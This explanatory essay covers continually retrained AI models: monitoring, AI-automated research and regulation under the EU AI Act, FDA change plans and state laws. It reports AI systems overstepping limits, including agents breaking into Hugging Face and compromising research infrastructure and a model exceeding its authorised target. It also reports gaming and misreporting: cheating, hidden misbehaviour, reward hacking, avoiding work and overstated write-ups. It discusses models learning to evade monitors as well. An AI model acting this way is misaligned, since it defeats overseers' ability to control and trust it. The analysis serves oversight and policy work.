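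A monitor's measured accuracy can also become outdated. In experiments described by METR (2026), agents worked on a side task alongside their main one, and another model, the monitor, reviewed their actions to detect this. Detection depended on how capable the monitor was compared with the agent. If a company improves its agent several times a day but its monitor only once a quarter, last quarter's detection rate may no longer hold.

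A lack of alarms from a monitor also doesn't show that a model is behaving well. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour fairly openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also catch something worse. If later models appeared much better behaved, METR would worry that they had learned to evade detection, which can't be ruled out without deep access to a company's internal systems. The danger is greatest when developers use the alarms to train the model, because an update that makes flagged behaviour less likely may remove the behaviour or only the signs that the monitor recognises. OpenAI avoids training against the model's written reasoning for this reason.

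### How well people supervise automated decisions

Each of these safeguards relies on a person to act on a warning or question a passing result. *Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too heavily on automatic recommendations. In simulated-flight experiments, people with a reliable but imperfect computer aid were worse than people without one at noticing problems the aid failed to flag. People with the aid also sometimes followed its advice when their own instruments contradicted it.

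OpenAI's decision to release the sycophantic GPT-4o update despite its expert testers' unease looks similar. One episode can't establish how common this is, and OpenAI's staff may simply have weighed the evidence badly. But a number from a large test is easier to defend in a meeting than an uneasy feeling.

A fast loop makes good supervision harder. At 33 releases a week, spending an hour reviewing each one is almost a full-time job, and some arrive at night. If one release in 100 has a serious fault that the gate missed, the reviewer will approve good versions for about three weeks before seeing a bad one, and by then may be approving releases out of habit.

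A company can test its reviewers by occasionally inserting a checkpoint with a known fault and recording how many reviewers stop it. It can also ask reviewers for their judgement before showing them the gate's result. Without such measurements, a signature on every release shows only that a person was present.

### The case for frequent small updates

Frequent updates can also help oversight. When a company combines many changes into one release, as OpenAI did with the GPT-4o update, staff may struggle to tell which change caused a fault. Small releases make the cause easier to find. They also let the company release a fix the same day, which is part of what Jackson and colleagues mean when they compare attempted reward hacks to bug reports.

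After correcting a failure, a developer can also add a permanent test for it. OpenAI reruns attacks that succeeded against earlier models to make sure that GPT-6 Astra resists them. After the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, it built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond what it is allowed to do. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. A company that frequently corrects failures and adds tests for them can build up a useful collection, although each test covers a kind of failure that has already happened.

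The benefit of faster repair depends on how long people take to notice the fault. If they notice after a day and the correction takes five hours, users are exposed for 29 hours. With monthly releases, they might be exposed for a month. But if a security hole stays hidden for a year, the length of the release cycle makes almost no difference to the exposure, and frequent releases may have introduced many more such holes in the meantime.

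Fixing a model quickly doesn't require retraining it. OpenAI took two steps to stop GPT-4o's flattery, and neither involved training. A company could reverse a release within hours and still take weeks to approve a new one. It would learn more slowly from its users, but evaluators would have time to finish testing a version while people were still using it.

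## When AI systems also do the research and engineering

Cursor's training loop can update Composer's weights several times a day, but staff choose the training algorithm, the reward and the tests, and the software uses these until a person changes them. AI systems could take over this work too, by writing the training code, building practice environments, designing rewards and choosing experiments.

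Rolling a model back to an earlier version doesn't fix a mistake in the training procedure. If an agent has put a bug into the program that calculates the reward, every new round of training will reproduce the fault until staff repair the code.

### Which parts of the recipe AI already changes

The end point of this trend is *recursive self-improvement*, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor without human help. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, says "We are not there yet", but reports that the company delegates a growing share of AI development to AI.

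Each part of the recipe has at least a small documented example, and *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists several. In Andrej Karpathy's Autoresearch, an agent repeatedly revises the training code for a small language model. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, coding agents modify their own code, and the system keeps new versions according to their scores on programming benchmarks. In both cases, people set the measure of success.

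The Databricks search agents trained on questions that a model had written, a simple form of environment building. Models can also devise a measure of progress. When Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) withheld the official scoring method from two Claude models in *TasteVal*, both models built their own test sets in almost every run.

There is less public detail about products. In July 2026 OpenAI advertised that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later training of a smaller model, Luna, and had saved researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues point out that OpenAI's 81-page system card, its main safety document for the release, doesn't mention this.

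### How much faster Anthropic is improving its models

The most detailed outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over eleven weeks, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff examined Anthropic's internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, and interviewed about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks.

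According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the main estimate is that scores on Anthropic's capability index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. That last figure may be lower because the index understated the capabilities of Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the later rise look too steep.

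Recent unreleased models make it hard to argue that progress jumped once and then continued at its old rate. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that public models alone could suggest that pattern.

METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration, but calls the estimate substantially uncertain. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, although researchers described "signs of life".

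Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that the 80% figure gives AI too much credit. Researchers need compute to test ideas as well as to train finished models, and a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more of it. Tadepalli uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher:

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

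If AI doubles the effective amount of labour and compute stays the same, progress speeds up by a factor of 2^0.55, or about 1.46. If research compute doubles as well, progress becomes twice as fast, but part of that gain comes from the extra compute. Tadepalli estimates that AI's share falls below half once research compute is counted.

One could reasonably defend the 80% figure as an account of the past year by crediting AI with making the extra compute worth buying. But a forecaster still needs to separate the effect of AI labour from that of compute, because AI labour may keep growing after chips become scarce.

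Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders have to take that largely on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help competitors.

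The exact figure matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that crossing it requires Anthropic to observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with automation as a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the redacted parts, concludes from the public version that Anthropic has probably crossed the threshold.

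In the public version of an August document, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, the company called it plausible that the speedup had exceeded that factor. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold.

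### What agents do inside OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, agents in the company's research organisation ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Until June, they had run for less time in total than people worked. The median researcher, ranked by use of agents, was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at public prices.

In January the agents mostly wrote code for research and infrastructure. By August they were also doing much more technical support and experiment monitoring. High-level planning was still a very small fraction of what they wrote, and people set research priorities, judged which results to pursue and decided whether to deploy a system. People also intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

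These figures measure how much agents work, not how much they advance research. The number of experiments per researcher also reached a record, but OpenAI's compute had grown considerably. Similarly, Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

METR's (2026) review of an earlier Anthropic risk report found that the company's survey of how much AI helps its staff provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because the sample was small and the questions were coarse.

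### Better than experts at choosing experiments

Jaffe and Sherburn tested whether models can choose good experiments, separately from whether they can program. The model under test proposed an experiment, and a second model, Claude Opus 4.8, wrote the code, ran it on one AI chip and reported the result. The first model then proposed another experiment, and the cycle repeated until it had used 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours had passed. The eight tasks included selecting training data and making models resist hostile prompts. The researchers recruited 24 human experts to work under the same conditions and used the best human attempt at each task as the baseline.

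They then compared how much compute the model and the expert needed to reach the same score. If an expert needs 40 hours of compute and a model needs 20, the model has a *compute multiplier* of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The best models' multiplier had doubled about every three months since December 2025, but their final scores, regardless of compute, doubled only every 14.6 months and showed no acceleration.

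Opus 5.5 did not need to invent anything to do this well. The researchers had another model classify 540 submissions by originality, and it found none with an important component that was not already in the literature. Most of the stronger submissions combined known techniques. The human experts' submissions contained no such inventions either, so within 40 hours of chip time both groups were mainly competing at choosing and combining known techniques.

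The models still had weaknesses as scientists. The strongest experts first measured how much results varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its results.

### Much worse at inventing methods

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI tested whether two models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models, which already knew of the human method, did better but did not fully solve the task.

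Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the central questions of two unpublished research papers, one about the personalities that language models adopt and one about detecting when data in a table have changed. Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and access to additional chips. The researchers who wrote the papers then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

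The agents did all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing faulty computing environments. But the reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had started with sensible hypotheses, similar to the human authors' own, but dropped the ambitious ones within ten hours after small, inconclusive tests. The agent working on personalities had planned about 42 hours of open exploration but stopped after five. Neither agent spent half of its budget for model use. GPT-5.6 Sol later failed in similar ways on one of the papers.

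| Test | What the AI received | What it had to supply | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| TasteVal | A problem and a quick, reliable score | Experiments and conclusions | Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best experts |
| TasteVal with the scoring hidden | A problem | The same, plus a measure of progress | Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54 |
| Epoch AI's test | A goal that people had already reached | A new training method | 15% and 2% of the human method's gain |
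| Unpublished papers | An open question | A method, evidence and a sense of what would answer the question | Both papers rejected |

These results are compatible because the tests require different things. When a test returns a score quickly, a model can try many combinations of known techniques and keep whichever works. A new method may score badly until someone has developed it, so a researcher needs a reason other than the score to keep working on it. This resembles the finding that RL often makes a model more reliable at familiar steps but helps less when a solution requires an idea the model almost never produces.

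Part of the difference may also come from the models' ages. Opus 4.8, which wrote the rejected papers, had a multiplier of 0.84 on TasteVal, so it was no better than the experts at choosing experiments either. The drop when the researchers hid the scoring is suggestive, but it was measured on only four tasks and was not statistically significant. In addition, the experts in that comparison could see their scores.

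Agents can also choose a research question. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes a system that produced five papers without research input from people. AI reviewers rated the papers at or just below workshop standard, with low novelty.

### Bottlenecks and forecasts

AI systems that do research very quickly could still be held up by the work they can't do. OpenAI expects the tasks hardest to automate to take up more of researchers' time and become the important bottlenecks. Suppose AI does 80% of the work on a project ten times as fast and leaves the other 20% unchanged. The project then takes 28% of its former time, which makes it about 3.6 times as fast. Even if AI did its share instantly, the project would be only five times as fast.

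Compute is another limit. In the model Tadepalli uses, ten times as much research labour with the same compute makes progress only about 3.5 times as fast. Choosing better experiments would partly ease this limit, because a researcher with a multiplier of 2 gets twice as much from the same chip time. But TasteVal used one chip per run, and nobody has shown that the multiplier carries over to the huge training runs at leading companies.

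The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario "AI 2027", expects AI to overcome these limits soon. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, every author thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. Before the update, even the author with the earliest forecast had put the chance of it arriving before 2029 at only 50%. They now see a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

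Their main evidence is the estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that many other people reconsidered their forecasts in response to METR's assessment. One of them is Patel, who in 2025 doubted that training on ready-made environments was a sign that AGI was imminent, and who now expects superintelligence by 2030. Because these revisions draw on the same assessment, their agreement adds little independent support.

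Jaffe and Sherburn also put the recent TasteVal trend into an earlier version of the AI Futures Project's model, which moved the median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation, not a forecast, because progress could slow if further gains require new ideas. The 2027 forecast would come true only if AI became good at the inventive work it recently did badly. AI's rapid improvement at choosing experiments is a reason to take that possibility seriously, but not direct evidence that its ability to invent is improving as fast.

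### More work to review and fewer people who know it

People can lose track of what agents are doing even before full recursive self-improvement. At OpenAI's mid-August ratio, agents do about 25 hours of work per person each workday. A researcher who spent two hours a day reviewing that work would have to cover more than 12 hours of it per hour. Much of it is probably routine, but the reviewer has to know which parts aren't.

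Engineers also learn how a system works by writing and repairing it. OpenAI reports that its researchers now post fewer requests for technical help in one of the main internal channels, and that one team has stopped holding help sessions because agents do the troubleshooting. This saves time, and OpenAI doesn't report any loss of understanding. Still, if agents do most of the repairs, fewer people may know the training system well enough to recognise an unusual fault.

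A company can use AI reviewers to keep up, but it needs to check their judgements too. In the experiment with unpublished papers, AI reviewers raised many of the human experts' objections but mixed them with minor ones. The agents responded mostly by adding caveats to their papers. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient of their external AI reviewers. The agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft in fifteen rounds, but Kirgis and colleagues point out that this doesn't show it can recognise good research, because it may reject everything.

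They suggest that a reliable AI reviewer could provide the reward for training AI systems to do better research. But those systems could learn to exploit the reviewer's blind spots, as they could with any AI judge, and a company that also used the reviewer to approve their work would have no independent check.

TasteVal used an auditor based on Opus 5.5 to look for cheating in every run, including Opus 5.5's own. The researchers confirmed the cases it flagged, but this step can't reveal cheating the auditor missed.

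People can still stop automated research. After finding in July that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service that ran its training environments and, for two weeks, paused RL on the latest models it meant to deploy. In August it restricted work on its Astra models over concerns about their hacking ability. In the following week, the computing capacity assigned to RL on those models fell by 59.2%, but work on other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity. Restricting one model can therefore reduce the danger from that model without slowing the company's research much.

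### Using AI labour for oversight

OpenAI argues that an automated AI researcher can also be an automated safety researcher. The agents that write more code could also test more of it, attack new models to find weaknesses, and read every log, which people have never had time to do. The low price of AI work makes this plausible. An average TasteVal run with Opus 5.5 cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a human expert, so a company could run about 32 AI investigations for the price of one by a human. METR used AI, mostly for data analysis, when it assessed Anthropic.

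More testing helps most when it is clear whether a test has succeeded, as when a program breaks through a security barrier and so reveals a weakness. It is much harder to check whether a model has good intentions, and that work is closer to the open-ended research at which agents have done badly. AI labour could therefore improve models' capabilities faster than people's understanding of them, even if a company assigned equal resources to both.

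How a company divides its resources also matters, and outsiders know little about it. METR had planned to check how Anthropic split its compute between capabilities and safety, but Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped that part of the assessment midway, before METR had reached a conclusion.

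## Rules for systems that keep learning

Companies decide how thoroughly to test a checkpoint and who must sign off on it, unless a law or a regulator decides for them. Product rules usually require an assessment before the first sale and another after any major change, which suits products that rarely change. A company that releases a new version every five hours ships about 1,750 versions a year. Requiring an official assessment of each one would force the company to stop the retraining loop, but if only major changes required an assessment, the company might never make a change large enough to need one.

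Regulators can avoid this dilemma by approving a range of future changes in advance or by requiring checks on fixed dates. The European Union and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) both use advance approval, while American state laws rely partly on scheduled checks.

### When a change needs a new assessment in the EU

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places its strictest requirements on *high-risk* systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Before selling such a system, its provider must complete a *conformity assessment* showing that the system meets requirements on matters like data, accuracy and human oversight. A *substantial modification* requires a new assessment. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines this as a change to a system already on the market that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment. The change must also affect the system's compliance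 or alter its intended purpose.

*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from CERRE, a Brussels think tank that had input from Apple and Microsoft, gives the example of a retailer that buys a tool to rank applicants for entry-level shop jobs. Its personnel department then uses the tool to judge existing staff for promotion, gives it their attendance records and adds a feature that analyses applicants' videos. Together these changes are likely to be a substantial modification. Routine retraining on the last twelve months of applications is harder to classify. It keeps the same purpose but may make the tool slightly less accurate for some demographic groups.

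The Act, as reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Article 43.4*, makes an exception for systems that continue to learn. Changes are not substantial modifications if the provider "pre-determined" them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. The European Commission's *Recital 128* page adds that the provider must have assessed the changes at that time. CERRE concludes that learning from users can qualify for the exception, but only while the system stays within the limits set in the risk assessment.

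Suppose the provider of a hiring tool plans to retrain it every month. The provider commits to keeping accuracy above 85% and the gap between the shortlisting rates of equally qualified men and women below 5 percentage points. A new version with 88% accuracy and a 3-point gap needs no new assessment. A version with a 7-point gap exceeds the limit and may need one, even if the provider changed only the data.

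The provider therefore has a reason to declare a broad range, and CERRE describes the scope of the first assessment as a strategic choice. Often nobody outside the company reviews that choice beforehand. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 43*, providers assess their own systems in seven of the eight listed areas of use, including employment and education. So the same company can propose the range, approve it and judge whether each update stayed within it, although national authorities can investigate later.

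### Feedback loops, human oversight and monitoring

Under the Act, developers of high-risk systems that keep learning must also reduce, as far as possible, the risk of biased outputs influencing later inputs, according to the European Commission's *Article 15* page. For example, a hiring tool may favour graduates of one university, so the employer hires more of them. The records of successful employees then contain more of those graduates, and retraining on those records strengthens the preference.

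This rule fits bias better than it fits reward hacking. When Composer learned to make broken tool calls, the fault lay in how Cursor's software scored them, and a rule about biased outputs may not cover that. It is also unclear how far the rule covers exogenous feedback, such as applicants learning to write their CVs for the tool.

*Article 14* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively for as long as it is in use. According to activeMind.legal's text of the article, they must be able to interpret the system's output correctly, stay alert to automation bias, override or reverse an output, and halt the system safely. These powers mostly concern individual decisions. For example, a recruiter can reject Tuesday's ranking of candidates but may not know that a different version of the system produced Monday's unless the provider says so.

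Of the Act's rules, the monitoring duty best suits a fast retraining loop because it needs no triggering event. Under *Article 72*, as set out on the European Commission's page, providers must collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime and check that it still meets the requirements. Where relevant, they must also study how it interacts with other AI systems. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for monitoring plans. The duty's effectiveness will depend heavily on what each plan measures, since OpenAI was also monitoring GPT-4o's performance before and during the sycophantic release.

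### Later deadlines and general-purpose models

These duties do not yet apply in practice. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law, postponed the main rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market before those dates must comply only if their designs change significantly afterwards, but systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A hiring tool launched in 2026 could therefore change a great deal by 2029 without any single update that clearly brings it under the rules.

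The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. Providers must keep these models' technical documentation up to date. If a model poses a systemic risk, the provider must also evaluate it, reduce the risk and report serious incidents. But general-purpose models don't go through a conformity assessment. CERRE points out that systems built on them usually have no assessed baseline either, so a regulator has no fixed version to compare later ones with.

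The Commission's Joint Research Centre has studied how to tell when a modified general-purpose model should count as a new one. One approach compares the original and modified models' capabilities or their answers to the same questions. The other uses indirect measures of how much the developer altered the model. Either could help with a large update, but when a system retrains itself frequently, the result depends on which earlier version the regulator compares it with.

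Training a model on its users' interactions also makes it harder to separate testing from release. The Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. CERRE notes that companies often route some users to a new version to collect feedback. Every release of Composer is partly such a test, and CERRE considers the status of these tests uncertain.

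### Change plans for medical devices

A manufacturer often needs the FDA's authorisation to sell a medical device in the United States, and significant changes to the device can require another application. A *predetermined change control plan* lets the manufacturer get certain changes authorised along with the device. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024) says this may be particularly useful for AI devices that should evolve over time.

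Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, lists the three parts that the FDA recommends:

- a description of the planned modifications;
- the method for developing, validating and implementing them;
- an assessment of their impact.

The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that manufacturers describe in detail how they will manage data, retrain the software, evaluate its performance and deliver the update.

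Suppose a company sells software that flags possible strokes on brain scans, and wants to retrain it twice a year as hospitals buy new scanners. Its plan describes only retraining for new scanners. The method sets aside 2,000 scans for testing and requires each new version to find at least 90% of strokes while raising false alarms on no more than 12% of healthy scans. The impact assessment covers whether training on new scanners could make the software worse on old ones, and how the tests would reveal this. A version that finds 92% of strokes with 10% false alarms can go to hospitals without a new application. A version for children's scans would need one, because the plan doesn't mention children. Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* confirms that some modifications still require a new submission.

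The FDA's approach resembles the EU's exception for planned changes, but the FDA reviews the plan before the manufacturer can use it. The manufacturer still tests each later version itself. The guidance sets out what the FDA will consider, but it does not show how many devices have an authorised plan or whether any of them learns continuously from patients.

### State laws on frontier models

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers the most powerful general models. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains that a developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. This report includes the release date, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and say what part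 outsiders played in them. Developers don't need anyone's approval to deploy the model.

The law doesn't define "substantially modified", which leaves developers a lot of discretion. An older California rule, also described on CalMatters' *SB 53* page, requires developers to publish information about training data when they substantially modify a generative AI system. That rule defines the term as an update that materially changes what the system does or how well it performs, including changes that result from retraining. Even under that definition, a developer could treat each five-hour update as too small to count.

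SB 53 also counts a model as a frontier model only if its training used more than 10²⁶ operations. According to Kaplan, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer, so the reporting duty may not cover them. But later RL counts towards the total, so a company that keeps training the same model could cross the threshold during an otherwise ordinary update. It would need to keep a running total to notice.

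Other duties have deadlines. Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025) reports that large developers must review their safety frameworks at least once a year. They must also send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident. A company that releases a new version every five hours could release 72 more in those 15 days and about 440 between quarterly summaries.

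New York and Illinois add duties that also apply regardless of an update's size. The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (2026) that the New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives large developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, enough time for 14 more versions. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same date and will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. Auditors can examine how a company tests and releases its models, even if the versions they review are soon out of date.

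### Recording what a system optimises

Laws that concentrate on models can miss the reward, which in a fast loop lasts much longer than any checkpoint. Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, propose a document that records what a system optimises and how that changes. Developers often publish *model cards*, which describe a particular model. A *Reward Report* also includes a changelog that explains each revision in light of earlier ones. It has six sections:

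| Section | Main contents |
|---|---|
| System details | Who deploys the system, when, and how to contact them |
| Optimisation intent | The goal, the measures in the reward, other measures to watch, and known ways to game the reward |
| Institutional interface | Who has a stake in the system and how they can contest its decisions |
| Implementation | How the reward works, where the data come from and how often the system retrains |
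| Evaluation | The tests, their results and how well they predict real behaviour |
| Maintenance | When to revisit the report, which events require an earlier review, and the changelog |

The second section separates the measures that the system learns to improve from those that people watch independently. This separation would have been useful for Composer. If the reward includes the quality of edits, staff can separately watch the share of responses that contain an edit, and a sharp fall would suggest that the model is avoiding work. A review can also start when a measure leaves its safe range or when a designated group of affected people demands an audit.

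The main worked example is BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in 2022 and planned to improve using feedback from its users. The report on it raises practical questions, including how often Meta will retrain the model, what outputs would make the designers take it offline and who can veto its public use. The other examples are MuZero, a DeepMind game-playing program, the film recommender MovieLens and a traffic-control system called Project Flow.

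There is little evidence that companies have adopted Reward Reports. Gilbert and colleagues maintain a public collection of them on GitHub, and Meta's BlenderBot team helped with the main example. That example shows that researchers can write a useful report with a company's cooperation, but not that companies write them regularly. None of the laws above requires a Reward Report.

### One coding assistant under each set of rules

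The developer of Heron, a hypothetical coding assistant, built it on another company's open model and updates it every five hours, using programmers' reactions as the reward. *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* (Endal, Vcric and colleagues, 2025) explains that a company that modifies a general-purpose model may itself become a provider under the Act, so Heron's developer can't assume that the original company bears all the duties.

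| Rules | Would a routine update trigger a check? | What the rules approve or record |
|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems | No, because writing code is not a listed use | A system, plus a declared range of changes |
| EU, general-purpose models | Only if it makes Heron a new model, and the boundary is unclear | Documentation and risks of a model, without prior approval |
| FDA-style change plan | Yes, the developer must test each version, but only changes outside the plan go to the agency | A device and the procedure for changing it |
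| California's SB 53 | Only if Heron is a frontier model and the developer considers the update substantial | A published report on a model, without prior approval |
| Reward Report | Only if it meets a condition that the developer chose | The reward and the procedure, without approval |

The FDA has no authority over an ordinary coding assistant, so that row shows what would happen if another regulator copied its approach. Heron could also come under the EU's high-risk rules if an employer used it to rank programmers for promotion. The company that changed its purpose would then become the provider of a high-risk system and need a conformity assessment.

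Suppose Heron begins to avoid difficult edits by asking questions, as Composer did. The share of responses that contain an edit starts at 60% and falls by 0.6 points with each release, so after a week it is about 40%. SB 53 wouldn't help, because no single update is large and the problem doesn't involve catastrophic risk. The EU's monitoring duty wouldn't apply to an ordinary coding assistant. A change plan that allowed a fall of at most 5 points from the version the regulator examined would block the ninth release, after 45 hours. A Reward Report with the same limit would trigger a review at that point, but nobody could force the developer to act on it. If either document compared each version only with the one before, no release would exceed the limit.

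### Approving results that nobody has seen

A regulator that approves a procedure for updating software is approving versions that don't yet exist. The official who authorised the stroke software's plan may have examined the first version carefully but has never seen the fifth. If approval is meant to let someone independent judge what reaches patients, approving a procedure seems a poor substitute for reviewing each version.

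Defenders of these plans can reply that approving a fixed model also involves unseen results. The first version of the stroke software will read thousands of scans that no official has looked at, and its approval rests on a test of a sample. Under a good plan, the manufacturer applies the same kind of test to each later version, with a pass mark it can't lower when a version falls short. The regulator hasn't seen those versions, but it has accepted the way they are tested.

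This is a strong reply for a device that does one job and whose answers can be reliably checked. But even then, a new version can pass its own tests and cause problems in other systems. CERRE imagines a hospital where one program estimates the risk of surgery, and others use that estimate to advise on anaesthetic doses and set alarm thresholds on the wards. The first program's provider updates it to be more accurate for elderly patients. This slightly changes what the risk scores mean, so the alarms may become less reliable, even though the update followed its plan and nobody changed the alarm software. The monitoring that the EU requires could reveal the problem, but only after the hospital had started using the new version.

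The reply is weaker for Heron because an update to a language model, unlike an update to Lyft's matching algorithm, can change how it writes code, when it asks for permission and what it tells the user. No plan can list a test for every possible change.

More frequent updates also increase the total risk. If each update has a 1 in 1,000 chance of introducing a serious fault that the plan's tests miss, the chance of at least one such fault in a year is about 1% with monthly updates. Under the same procedure, it is about 83% with an update every five hours.

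A regulator could make each approval expire after a certain number of updates, so that independent evaluators would regularly examine the version in use. If Heron's approval lasted for 100 updates, it would expire after three weeks, which is less than the 20 business days that the EU's code of practice gives as the appropriate minimum for most evaluations. Heron's developer would have to slow the loop down, or restrict what the updates could change so that an approval could safely last longer.
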